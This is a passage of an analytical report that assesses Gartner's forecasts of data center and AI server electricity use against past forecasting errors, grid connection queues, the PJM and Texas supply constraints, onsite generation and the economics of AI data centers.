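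News reports presented the figures as the yearly consumption of all AI servers or all AI data centers. GIXtools' *Energy shortages threaten to restrict 40% of AI data centers by 2027*, a copy of a Network World article, gives the 260 TWh for 2024 as the consumption of AI-focused data centers. But the growth rates in Gartner's June 2026 table imply that AI servers used only about 52 TWh that year. For 2025, the old figure is 3.5 times the new one.

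Cooling cannot explain the difference. Gartner's current figures imply that AI used 147 TWh in 2025, less than half of 335 TWh, even with a proportional share of the electricity used by infrastructure. Assuming that AI servers always run at rated power cannot explain it either. Epoch AI's count implies that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, together with their supporting equipment, would use 263 TWh if they ran at full power all year, which is still below 335 TWh.

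The old figures are closer to Gartner's current totals for all data centers. They equal 75% of the total for 2025 and 71% of the totals for 2026 and 2027. They may have covered everything in the large data centers where companies were installing AI servers, including the conventional servers, but this is a guess because Gartner has not published a definition.

The definitions almost certainly differ, so the 48% fall is weak evidence of how accurate Gartner's forecasts are. If they were the same, Gartner would have overestimated AI servers' consumption 3.5-fold only a year ahead, a much worse error than the fall suggests.

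The 2024 announcement was also inconsistent about dates. Gartner described growth of up to 160% "over the next two years", but an increase from 195 TWh in 2023 to 500 TWh in 2027 is growth of 156% over four years.

Gartner predicted in the same announcement that power availability would constrain 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027. It is too early to judge this prediction, and outsiders may be unable to check the percentage even after 2027 because Gartner has not said publicly how severe a shortage has to be to count. Other evidence can still show whether power is scarce.

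### A mistaken comparison in the press

Some reports in June 2026 concluded that electricity use had already exceeded Gartner's 2024 forecast. TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* called the new figure of 565 TWh a 13% increase over an earlier forecast of 500 TWh. *数据中心扩张到2030年将撞上电力高墙，电网供应或无法跟上需求*, from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, also noted that the new figure was higher.

The 565 TWh figure is for all data centers in 2026, while the 500 TWh figure was for AI servers, however Gartner defined them, in 2027, so the two aren't comparable. Gartner's 2026 forecast for what it labeled AI servers fell from 401 to 175 TWh. The forecast it raised was for all data centers in 2030.

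CBINEWS also reported that Gartner's 2030 total exceeds the most aggressive scenario from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker. That comparison is more reasonable because both figures are totals.

### The claim that computers would use half of US electricity

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills (reprinted in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). They estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. By their estimate, the Internet used 8% of US electricity, and all computers and related equipment used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade.

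Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Berkeley Lab, and his colleagues checked the inputs and cut the estimate for the Internet by a factor of about eight in their memo *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999). In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000), Koomey estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, even including the electricity used to manufacture it. He also pointed out that US electricity sales grew 2.6% a year in the decade to 1995 but 2.1% a year afterward, just as Internet use took off.

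Much of the error came from overestimating how much power each device used. Mills assumed 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, but in *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) considered 200 watts more reasonable. Mills also assumed 1,000 watts for each router, a device that directs network traffic, but measurements showed that the vast majority drew 40 watts or less.

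Mills made a different mistake in the projection to 2010. He reasoned that because spending on computers was growing very fast, their electricity use would grow at a similar pace. Koomey and colleagues found no analysis of what equipment people would buy or how much power it would draw. New mainframes, for example, used a half or a third as much power as those made ten years earlier, although they were far more capable.

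Koomey and colleagues also calculated that if total electricity use matched the EIA's forecast at the time, the projection would require all other uses to fall by about a third by 2010, while the number of households grew by 12%. If total use instead grew by 3.5% a year, computers and related equipment would have to add 180 TWh to US consumption every year for 11 years. By comparison, under Gartner's 2026 forecast, data centers worldwide would add an average of 166 TWh a year from 2027 to 2030.

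Koomey later found that data centers used about 2% of US electricity and 1.3% of the world's in 2010, Trellis reports. These shares leave out office and home computers, so they are not directly comparable with the projection of one-half. But the most detailed forecast available in 2002 was that office and network equipment would use only 2 to 3.5% of US electricity in 2010.

The projection influenced people before it proved wrong. Koomey and colleagues found reports from five investment banks that cited the Forbes numbers with little or no mention that they were disputed. A large generator manufacturer considered changing its strategy to prepare for faster growth in demand, but became more cautious after seeing the measured data.

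Neither mistake applies as strongly to AI servers. Researchers have measured their power draw, and the plausible range of 50 to 80% of rated power is too narrow to allow a fivefold error. Spending is also a better guide to electricity use than it was in 1999, because each dollar spent on AI chips still adds about as many watts as before. If chips began to deliver more computing per watt without costing more per watt, Mills's mistake would apply again.

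### Why electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s

Koomey's projections in the mid-2000s were dire too, Morgan recalls. Data centers seemed to be heading for nearly 4% of the world's electricity use, but their share stayed below 2%. The recession that began in 2007 slowed purchases of servers. Virtualization, which lets one physical server do the work of several, also spread to ordinary machines, so companies could retire those that had been mostly idle.

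In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues measured how much energy such improvements saved. Koomey, one of the researchers, gives their main results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

| Worldwide, 2010 to 2018 | Change |
|---|---|
| Data center electricity use | from 194 to 205 TWh (+6%) |
| Computing work, counted in virtual machines | 6.5 times as much |
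| Data center network traffic | 11 times as much |
| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Physical servers | +30% |
| Servers needed for a given amount of work | one-fifth as many |
| Average PUE | −25% |

Electricity use per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, which almost canceled out the growth in computing.

An analyst who assumed in 2010 that electricity use would rise in step with network traffic would have predicted more than 2,100 TWh for 2018, ten times the actual figure. Some forecasts used similar methods. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) contrasts the actual 6% rise with earlier extrapolations of rapid growth over the decade. Those extrapolations relied on the mistaken assumption that efficiency would improve too slowly to offset rising demand.

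Extrapolations also do badly in reviews of published estimates. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* describes a review that traced the sources behind 258 estimates from 46 publications between 2007 and 2021. The only global models the review found credible came from Masanet's group and from Hintemann and Hinterholzer at Borderstep, a German research institute. The review predates Gartner's current forecasts, and anyone repeating it would have trouble tracing Gartner's sources.

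### The return of growth

The flat period ended soon after 2018. US data centers used 76 TWh that year and more than 200 TWh in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026), and their share of the country's electricity rose from 1.9% to 4.8%. Their electricity use grew by an average of about 15% a year. Worldwide, data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, and Gartner and the IEA estimate that they used 447 TWh and 485 TWh, respectively, in 2025. That is growth of 12 to 13% a year, compared with less than 1% a year from 2010 to 2018.

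People who expected electricity use to stay flat overestimated how long efficiency gains could offset growth in computing. Masanet and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that known ways of saving electricity could keep use roughly constant while computing doubled once more, if companies and governments kept pursuing them. At the growth rate of the 2010s, that doubling would have happened by about 2021.

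Some of the savings of the 2010s cannot be repeated. Virtualization saved electricity because conventional servers were often idle, but companies already try to keep their expensive AI servers busy. Overhead also has less room to fall. With an average PUE of 1.38, eliminating all cooling and power losses would cut total use by 28%, about enough to offset the growth Gartner expects in 2026. Each generation of AI servers has also drawn more power than the last. From 2010 to 2018, by contrast, the number of physical servers rose by only 30%, and they did far more work for the electricity they used.

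### Errors at short and long range

Forecasts from 451 Research, part of S&P Global, can be used to compare errors by how far ahead the forecasts looked. They cover grid power for hyperscale, leased and cryptocurrency-mining data centers in the United States. The June 2025 forecasts and the later figures come from S&P Global's May 2026 report, and the September 2025 forecasts come from S&P Global's coverage in autumn 2025. The table also includes Gartner's November 2025 forecast.

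| Forecast | Target | Predicted | Later figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research, June 2025 | End of 2025 | 58 GW | 64.4 GW | +11% |
| 451 Research, September 2025 | End of 2025 | 61.8 GW | 64.4 GW | +4% |
| 451 Research, June 2025 | 2030 | 117.1 GW | 183.2 GW | +56% |
| 451 Research, September 2025 | 2030 | 134.4 GW | 183.2 GW | +36% |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 2030 | 980 TWh | over 1,200 TWh | at least +22% |

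The later figures for 2030 are newer forecasts, not outcomes, so the true errors could be larger or smaller, and the original forecasts might even turn out closer. But a forecast that rises by more than half in ten months is very uncertain. EPRI raised its range for 2030 just as sharply between 2024 and 2026. The IEA's projection for 2030 has changed much less, though that does not necessarily make it accurate.

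Forecasts about two years ahead can be fairly accurate. In 2024, the IEA projected that data center electricity use would grow by more than 75% between 2022 and 2026, with a high estimate of 128%, according to GIXtools. The IEA's more recent figures imply about 330 TWh in 2022 and 555 to 561 TWh in 2026, an increase of about 70%. This comparison uses growth rather than totals because the 2024 projection may have covered a wider range of sites. The 2026 figure is still a projection.

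The short-range record supports Gartner's crossover date reasonably well. Gartner's figures put the electricity use of AI servers already running in 2026 at 175 TWh, about two-thirds of its forecast for AI servers in 2027. AI servers would have to use about 22% less electricity than forecast in 2027 not to overtake conventional servers. That is twice the largest short-range error in the table, but 451 Research forecasts totals, which are easier to predict than AI use alone. If AI accounted for a third of US data center power and caused the whole 11% error, the error in the AI part would be about 33%. Both of 451 Research's short-range forecasts were too low, and an error in that direction would make the crossover happen earlier than Gartner forecasts.

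Gartner's 2030 forecast deserves much less confidence. About 70% of the electricity it expects AI servers to use that year would go to capacity added after 2026, even if operators retired nothing. Companies have not bought most of that hardware yet, and manufacturers may not have finished designing it. By 2030, efficiency could improve faster than Gartner expects, as it did in the 2010s, or investment could fall, as it did in the recession.

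The claim that total use will more than double is safer, because it would hold even if use were 25% below the forecast 1,200 TWh. Gartner's previous forecast of 980 TWh also implied more than a doubling. But if the 1,200 TWh forecast is as far above the outcome as 451 Research's newest figure is above its June 2025 one, data centers would use only about 770 TWh in 2030, 72% more than in 2025.

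## Whether grid supply will fall short

Gartner forecasts that data centers will use over 1,200 TWh by 2030 and that grid supply will be "insufficient to meet the demands of future data center construction".

Data centers' forecast demand is too small to cause a worldwide electricity shortage. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total, which implies a total of about 31,700 TWh. Gartner's forecast of 1,200 TWh would be just under 4% of that. If the world's electricity use grows by 3% a year, as Morgan expects, Gartner's figures imply that data centers would account for about a sixth of the growth between 2025 and 2030.

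Utilities could probably supply enough power if the new data centers were spread evenly around the world. But companies build them in clusters, and faster than utilities can build lines and power plants. Gartner's claim therefore makes the most sense as a claim about particular grids in particular years.

### From request to connection

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date. The utility or the regional grid operator then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load when demand is highest. If they cannot, it designs upgrades, and the two sides settle who pays. The utility orders the equipment, builds the connection and usually supplies the site in stages. Projects that have applied but not yet been approved make up the interconnection queue.

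New power plants wait in a separate queue, so a grid operator can have a line ready for a data center before it has enough generation to serve the site, or have enough generation before the line is ready.

| What a project may need | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The data center itself | 2–3 years | IEA, 2025 |
| A large power transformer | up to 4 years | IEA, 2025 |
| A new transmission line in an advanced economy | 4–8 years | IEA, 2025 |
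| A new US power plant, from request to operation | about 5 years | Berkeley Lab, for plants completed in 2023 |
| A gas turbine for a US plant | up to 7 years | S&P Global, May 2025 |

These waits are probably no shorter now. The IEA reported in April 2026 that energy supply bottlenecks had tightened over the previous year and that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025.

A data center next to a transmission line with spare capacity may need only a substation and can connect soon after the building is finished, but one that needs a new line could stand empty for years. A six-year transmission project started in January 2027 would finish in 2033. Supply in 2030 therefore depends mostly on plants and lines that companies have already started, and on how well operators use the existing grid.

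### PJM's capacity shortfall

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, including the data center cluster in Northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to making capacity available in a future year. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for the year starting in June 2028 fell 6,831 MW, or 4.4%, short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short. Before these two auctions, PJM as a whole had never missed the requirement.

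PJM sets the requirement so that a supply shortage should occur no more than once in ten years. Missing it makes blackouts more likely, but not certain. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that installed capacity would still exceed the forecast peak of about 166 GW by 14.7%, compared with a target of 20%.

The auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, while the forecast peak rose by 1,375 MW, mostly because of large new customers. Committed coal capacity fell by 2,941 MW as plants retired or switched to gas. Total committed capacity still increased, but mainly because PJM now gives plants more credit for being available when supplies are tight.

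PJM capped the price at $325 per megawatt-day, about 11 times the price for 2024/25. The cap accounts for little of the immediate gap, because sellers offered only 1,277 MW more than PJM bought. If PJM had accepted every offer, it would still have been about 5,500 MW short. PJM acknowledges that a cap can discourage investment, but it held this auction only 23 months before the delivery year. Developers could hardly have built a new gas plant in that time, even at a much higher price.

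The size of the gap also depends on the demand forecast. In its January load forecast, PJM (2026) expected its summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year and reach 222 GW in 2036, an increase of 66 GW. Its 2021 forecast predicted growth of 0.3% a year, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*. But PJM also cut its forecast for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because it now counts large near-term projects only if they have firm commitments, such as a construction agreement. Without that cut, the July shortfall would have been well over 10 GW.

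The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, warned in December 2024 that more than half of North America faced an elevated or high risk of energy shortfalls over the next five to ten years. In its next long-term assessment, NERC projected that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW in ten years, about 70% more than the increase it had projected a year earlier. NERC relies on forecasts from utilities and grid operators, so any exaggeration in their figures carries over into its own.

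### Texas and the 2026 pause

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. By August 2026, it had received requests to connect more than 1,800 projects with a potential demand of over 474 GW, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). About 90% of the projects were data centers. By comparison, Gartner expects the "power demand" of all the world's data centers to reach 290 GW in 2030. A single Texas utility, Oncor, had almost that much in its pipeline, according to Penrod's *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (2026).

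ERCOT used to study each request individually. As the queue grew, ERCOT began preparing to study projects in groups, starting with a "Batch Zero" of 250 to 300 projects with requests totaling about 200 GW. That is more than twice the grid's record demand, set in July 2026.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit data center projects before approving any more connections. Developers must disclose their ownership, tax breaks, water and power use, and any generation of their own. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data center permits until the audit ends, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December and the Batch Zero study by April 2027.

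The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). It also estimated that 20% of the US pipeline was at risk (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). If both figures use the same definition, BloombergNEF counts about 250 GW of planned data centers nationwide, roughly half the amount in ERCOT's queue.

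The pause is weak evidence of a physical shortage of electricity. Abbott ordered it during a public backlash against data centers, and his stated reasons included water use and effects on neighborhoods as well as the grid. The effect on developers is much the same, because a site without permission to connect cannot use grid power even if nearby plants have power to spare. The pause should have little effect on electricity use in 2026 or 2027, since most sites that still lacked approval in August were probably years from full operation.

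### Restrictions around Dublin

Ireland limited new connections much earlier. In November 2021, its energy regulator told grid companies to judge applications by location, flexibility and whether the data centers could supply their own power. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it was unlikely to connect new data centers in the Dublin area before 2028. In December 2025, the regulator set new terms requiring large new data centers to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand.

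Irish data centers' metered consumption nevertheless almost doubled between 2021 and 2025. Operators had contracted for more power than they were using, so they could keep filling the sites those contracts covered after the rules changed. The restrictions probably explain some of the slowdown in yearly growth over that period. A local shortage of connections can therefore last for years while total consumption keeps rising.

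### Why requests overstate demand

Developers who do not know which utility can connect a project first may apply to several, so one planned data center can appear in the queues of several utilities or states. Others apply before they have financing or a customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a connection. ERCOT and data center companies told Texas regulators that many projects in the queue are unlikely to go ahead because they lack funding or tenants.

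When projects do go ahead, developers tend to request larger grid connections than they need at first and add servers gradually, according to the IEA. Requesting too much power is less of a burden than having to rejoin the queue for more.

The table below shows how much electricity use in 2030 would result from 100 GW of requests under two sets of hypothetical assumptions. Each percentage is the share of the previous row that remains.

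| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | 100 GW | 100 GW |
| Without duplicates | 70 GW (70%) | 90 GW (90%) |
| Built and connected by 2030 | 14 GW (20%) | 45 GW (50%) |
| Equipment installed by then | 9.8 GW (70%) | 40.5 GW (90%) |
| Average draw | 4.9 GW (50%) | 28.4 GW (70%) |
| Electricity used in the year | 43 TWh | 248 TWh |

Running 100 GW all year would take 876 TWh, so the two cases come to 5% and 28% of what the requests seem to imply. At the cautious rate, ERCOT's 474 GW of requests would use about 200 TWh a year, as much as Gartner expects all American data centers to use in 2026. At the generous rate, they would use nearly 1,200 TWh, which is Gartner's figure for the whole world in 2030. The generous assumptions cannot hold for Texas, and even the cautious ones look high.

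A gigawatt in a grid operator's forecast represents far more electricity than a gigawatt of requests in a queue. PJM expects yearly energy use to rise by 582 TWh between 2026 and 2036, or 8.8 TWh for each gigawatt of growth in its summer peak, which is what a 1 GW load would use running at full power all year. PJM's forecast already excludes much of the unbuilt and unused capacity that inflates a queue. By comparison, a gigawatt of installed data center capacity used 4.3 TWh in 2025, based on IEA figures, and a gigawatt of requests in the example above leads to between 0.4 and 2.5 TWh.

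Forecasts that have been through this kind of vetting can also be too low. PJM (2026) compared its forecast of large new loads, which are mostly data centers, with the actual peak in July 2025. In the four zones with published figures for both, actual demand was about 8.2 GW, compared with a forecast of about 7.6 GW. In the zone that covers Dominion's part of Virginia, demand was 12% above the forecast. The inflated queues in Texas therefore don't justify dismissing PJM's shortfall.

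ABC13 Houston reports that ERCOT has been unable to issue demand forecasts because of the size of the queue, so it is unclear how much new supply Texas needs by 2030.

### Flexible demand and conditional connections

Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when customers use the most power, and much of the capacity sits idle the rest of the time. PJM's forecast for 2026 works out to an average demand of 98 GW and a summer peak of 156 GW. If new data centers used less grid power during the busiest hours, PJM could serve many of them without new power plants.

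Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load US grids could take on if new customers could sometimes cut their use (*Rethinking Load Growth*, 2025). They added a constant new load to past hourly demand in each of 22 US grid regions and calculated how often the total would exceed the peak the region already plans for. Together, the regions could take on 76 GW if new customers could cut 0.25% of their yearly use, 98 GW if they could cut 0.5%, and 126 GW if they could cut 1%.

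A constant 76 GW would use 666 TWh a year, slightly more than Berkeley Lab's central projection for all American data centers in 2030. On this estimate, a shortage of generating capacity need not limit data center growth before then. But Norris and colleagues did not model transmission bottlenecks within each region. A region can have plenty of spare generation while the line to a particular data center is full, which is the more common problem in dense clusters such as Northern Virginia.

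The spare capacity also shrinks as data centers use it. Average demand in PJM is 62% of the summer peak in 2026, and PJM's forecast implies 74% in 2036. As more load runs around the clock, supplies are tight for more hours, and flexible customers would have to cut back more often.

A 2025 field trial tested whether AI computing can respond in this way. During a period of high demand in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power draw of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping its jobs within agreed performance limits. The cut lasted longer than the average interruption in the Duke study, which was about two hours. But a 25% cut would be too small in some hours of the Duke analysis, when new customers would have to give up half their load or more. The cluster was also tiny by current standards.

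Batteries can cover part of the difference. A 100 MW data center would need a 100 MWh battery to halve its grid use for two hours without slowing any work. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, installed mainly to smooth the rapid power swings of AI servers. Operators could also use them when grid supply is short, if someone paid them to.

Pausing a data center when the grid is strained seems to cost much less than waiting for a firm connection. An AI data center costs about $45,000 per kilowatt, using the middle of the IEA's range. Spread over five years, that is roughly $1 for every hour a kilowatt of capacity sits idle, several times the usual price of the electricity. Cutting 0.25% of yearly use is equivalent to about 22 idle hours, or $23 per kilowatt per year. A finished site that waits a year for a firm connection loses about $9,000 per kilowatt.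 Both figures are somewhat too high because buildings last much longer than five years, but this doesn't change the comparison.

Data center operators have been slow to offer flexibility. Customers in PJM can already earn money by agreeing to cut their use when supplies are tight, but the cuts they offered fell from 7.9 to 7.7 GW in the July auction. A data center with a firm connection has little to gain from such a deal, so the strongest incentive is an earlier connection for those still waiting.

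PJM is working on such an arrangement, which it calls "Connect and Manage". New data centers could connect before PJM has enough capacity to guarantee their supply if they agreed to cut their use when needed. To close the 6.8 GW gap this way, PJM would need customers with a combined peak demand of about 7.3 GW to accept these terms, because it requires only 0.94 MW of capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. PJM also planned a special auction to buy extra capacity.

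The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, is pushing other grid operators in the same direction. On June 18, 2026, it issued six orders finding that their rules for connecting large customers appeared inadequate, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. FERC wants operators to address, among other things, transmission service for flexible customers, faster studies, and power plants that serve adjacent data centers. It also approved a plan for the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, to offer large customers "non-firm" service, which means the operator can reduce their supply when the network is full.

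The June orders require grid operators to defend their rules or propose better ones, but do not themselves connect anyone to the grid. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to do so. New rules could still help by 2030, because adopting them takes less time than building a transmission line.

Data centers can also drop off the grid without warning, and a sudden loss of demand can destabilize a grid just as a sudden loss of supply can. In July 2024, a line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once, removing 1,500 MW of demand within seconds. NERC has since issued its highest level of alert on the problem, according to Utility Dive. Grid operators will be reluctant to connect large sites quickly until those sites can stay connected through such faults.

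### Why 1,200 TWh cannot measure a shortage

Gartner's forecast already allows for delayed and canceled projects, so 1,200 TWh is roughly what the company expects data centers to use after any power shortage has limited them. The figure does not include the additional electricity they would use if they had better access to power.

A forecast of data centers' electricity consumption doesn't measure the shortage, because they can't consume more than the grid delivers. Suppose the world's grids can deliver 1,200 TWh to data centers in 2030. A correct forecast of consumption would be 1,200 TWh whether companies want 1,250 TWh or 1,600 TWh, but the shortage would grow from 50 TWh to 400 TWh. Gartner has not published an estimate of unmet demand or named the regions where it expects supply to fall short.

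A worse shortage of grid supply would lower the forecast. If long delays in Texas and Virginia led Gartner to cut its 2030 figure to 1,100 TWh, readers might think the pressure on grids was easing. Weak demand for AI would also lower the figure, and consumption data alone could not show which was the cause.

Gartner's claim is very easy to satisfy as worded, because some developers will almost certainly be waiting for power somewhere in 2030, as they are now. A useful test would need a threshold for some measure, such as the amount of finished data center capacity without a grid connection, the average wait for a connection, or the number of hours in which grid operators interrupt supply to flexible customers. No one publishes worldwide data over time for any of these.

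Capacity auctions are among the few regular measurements of whether a region is expected to have enough supply. PJM scheduled its next one for December 2026. It covers June 2029 to May 2030, so it will be PJM's first auction to include part of 2030, when Gartner predicts a shortage.

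## Whether access to power decides who can expand

Gartner's Linglan Wang calls power security "the new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins" in AI. The phrase means that access to electricity limits how fast companies can grow and affects their profits. Company records partly support the claim about growth. Profits depend much more on when a site gets power than on the price of that power.

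### What the cloud companies report

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all reported in July 2026 that they were short of capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could not meet all customer demand in 2026 and expected the same in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). After Microsoft's earnings call that week, Foley (2026) concluded that Microsoft's cloud customers should expect continuing constraints. Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet's AI capex problem grows* (2026) reported that demand was also outpacing investment at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

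"Capacity" here means working computers, which need chips, a building and power. The companies did not say how much of the shortage was due to power. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had named computing capacity as his top worry and listed "power, land, supply chain constraints" as the limits on it.

An executive who lists several constraints on expansion may be right about all of them, because several limits can apply at nearly the same level of capacity. Suppose a company can get enough chips for 1.2 GW of computing but power for only 1 GW. More power would let it grow, but only by 20% before it ran out of chips.

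Executives also have a reason to stress supply problems, because weak demand would worry investors more. But signed customer contracts support what the executives say. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a backlog of $496 billion in July, equal to nearly three years of sales at the then-current rate.

The shortage has not stopped these companies from expanding. Amazon (2026) reports that AWS added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, while Gartner forecasts that worldwide data center electricity use will rise by 57% from 2025 to 2027. Microsoft (2026) reports adding another gigawatt between April and June. Over the preceding year, it had nearly halved the time it takes to put newly delivered GPUs to work in its largest regions. If a worsening power shortage had left many delivered GPUs idle there, that time would probably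 have risen.

Doubling capacity in two years means growth of 41% a year. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Revenue would then grow about as fast as power capacity, as one would expect if capacity limited revenue growth.

These cases cannot show how much faster the companies would have grown with more power. The companies report the data centers they built but not those they gave up on because no utility could serve them in time. The cases also come from a few of the world's richest companies, and a smaller firm that cannot get a connection may never appear in any record.

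### Building power plants onsite

Companies' spending to avoid waiting for the grid is better evidence of whether power limits their expansion than their statements to investors. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in four months, using truck-mounted gas turbines and engines for power. In October 2025, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant for a site in Texas, the largest such order at the time. Twelve suppliers had each won orders for more than 400 MW of onsite gas generation at American data centers.

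Many of these plants provide "bridge power". The data center starts on its own generators, moves to the grid when a connection is ready and keeps the generators as backup. Pandey and colleagues give these costs and waiting times for the main types of equipment:

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months to deliver, 2–4 weeks to install |
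| Smaller industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months to deliver |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months to deliver, up to 10 months to install the larger ones |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | a few weeks to install after delivery |

The largest turbines use fuel more efficiently, but manufacturers are taking orders for 2028 and 2029, and a plant then takes 24 to 30 months to build and test. Renting truck-mounted units avoids most of the wait if any are available. Air pollution permits can take a year or more even in Texas, and permitting has already delayed one of Oracle's gigawatt-scale sites.

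A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. The American grid supplies power 99.93% of the time on average, so it fails for about six hours a year. Pandey and colleagues suggest matching that reliability at a 200 MW data center with 26 engines of 11 MW each or nine turbines of 30 MW each. The engines could produce 43% more power than the site needs, and the turbines 35% more. The IEA finds that onsite gas plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve.

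The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is 8 to 15% of the growth Gartner forecasts in worldwide "power demand" from 2025 to 2030. If the IEA's figure measures generating capacity and includes spare generators, these plants could support about 9 to 21 GW of data centers. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building.

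The IEA also doubts that onsite gas would get power to the industry as a whole any faster, because turbines are scarce. Most data center operators still prefer the grid. Pandey and colleagues report that every major AI cluster except Musk's ran on grid power at the end of 2025. Onsite gas can help one company open a large site before its rivals, but it cannot supply most of the growth Gartner forecasts.

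Nuclear power will add even less new supply in the near term. Pandey and colleagues do not expect small reactors, or data centers next to existing nuclear plants, to lead to much new generation within about three years. A contract with an existing plant can secure power for one company, but it leaves less for everyone else unless the plant would otherwise have closed.

### The costs of a one-gigawatt site

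Epoch AI models the yearly cost of an American data center with 1 GW of NVIDIA GB200 racks. The racks draw 71% of their capacity on average, and the PUE is 1.14, so the site uses 7.1 TWh a year. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $590 million.

| One-gigawatt AI data center | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.6 |
| Chips, buildings and all other costs | 7.9 |
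| Total cost | 8.5 |
| Revenue | 10–12 |

The revenue estimate comes from Pandey and colleagues. The profit of about $2.5 billion is based on the middle of the revenue range and is only a rough guide, because the costs and revenue come from different firms. Epoch spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over their working lives and includes financing costs. If chips lasted only three years, the total cost would rise to about $13 billion a year and the site would lose money.

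The electronics manufacturer Foxconn gives a similar construction cost for NVIDIA's newer Rubin systems, at $47 billion per gigawatt. Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reports that 3,557 racks would cost $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total, leaving about $15 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for existing systems was $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for other costs.

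Foxconn's estimate of the annual electricity bill is $1.3 billion, more than twice Epoch's. That is about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site draws 1 GW all year. Annual depreciation on the equipment and buildings is still about six times as much.

A finished site that waits a month for power loses between $0.8 billion and $1 billion in revenue. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $0.6 billion over a year, or about three weeks' revenue. With Foxconn's electricity bill, it would cost about six weeks' revenue. Once a company has bought the chips, the connection date therefore matters much more than the price of power.

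A company that learns of the delay early can postpone some purchases. If it could postpone all of them, it would lose only its profit, about $0.2 billion a month. The table below shows how many months of delay would cost as much as paying double for electricity.

| Electricity at double the price | Extra cost | Equivalent delay, chips already bought | Equivalent delay, all spending postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
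| For one year | $0.6 billion | less than 1 month | about 3 months |
| For five years | $3.0 billion | about 3 months | about 14 months |

Onsite generation can therefore be worth its high price. With a PUE of 1.14 and 30 to 70% extra generating capacity, a one-gigawatt site would need about 1.5 to 1.9 GW of generators. At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, they would cost $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion. That would add 6 to 9% to the site's $44 billion cost and equals roughly three to four months of revenue. Peak cooling in a hot place such as Texas would raise the cost further.

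Doubling the price of electricity would cut the site's profit from about 23% of revenue to 17%. A six-month delay after the company had installed its chips would be much worse, turning a first-year profit of $2.5 billion into a loss of about $2.7 billion. Wang is right that secure power can protect margins, and it does so mainly by keeping expensive equipment from standing idle.

Amazon's accounts show no fall in profitability so far. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9% of sales. AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of sales, a margin of 39%, up from about 35% a year earlier. Scarce capacity may help a seller that already has power, because customers have fewer alternatives. But Amazon's recent spending will reduce its profits for years, because accounting rules spread the cost of servers over five or six years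 and of buildings over 30 or more.

### Memory, chip packaging and capital

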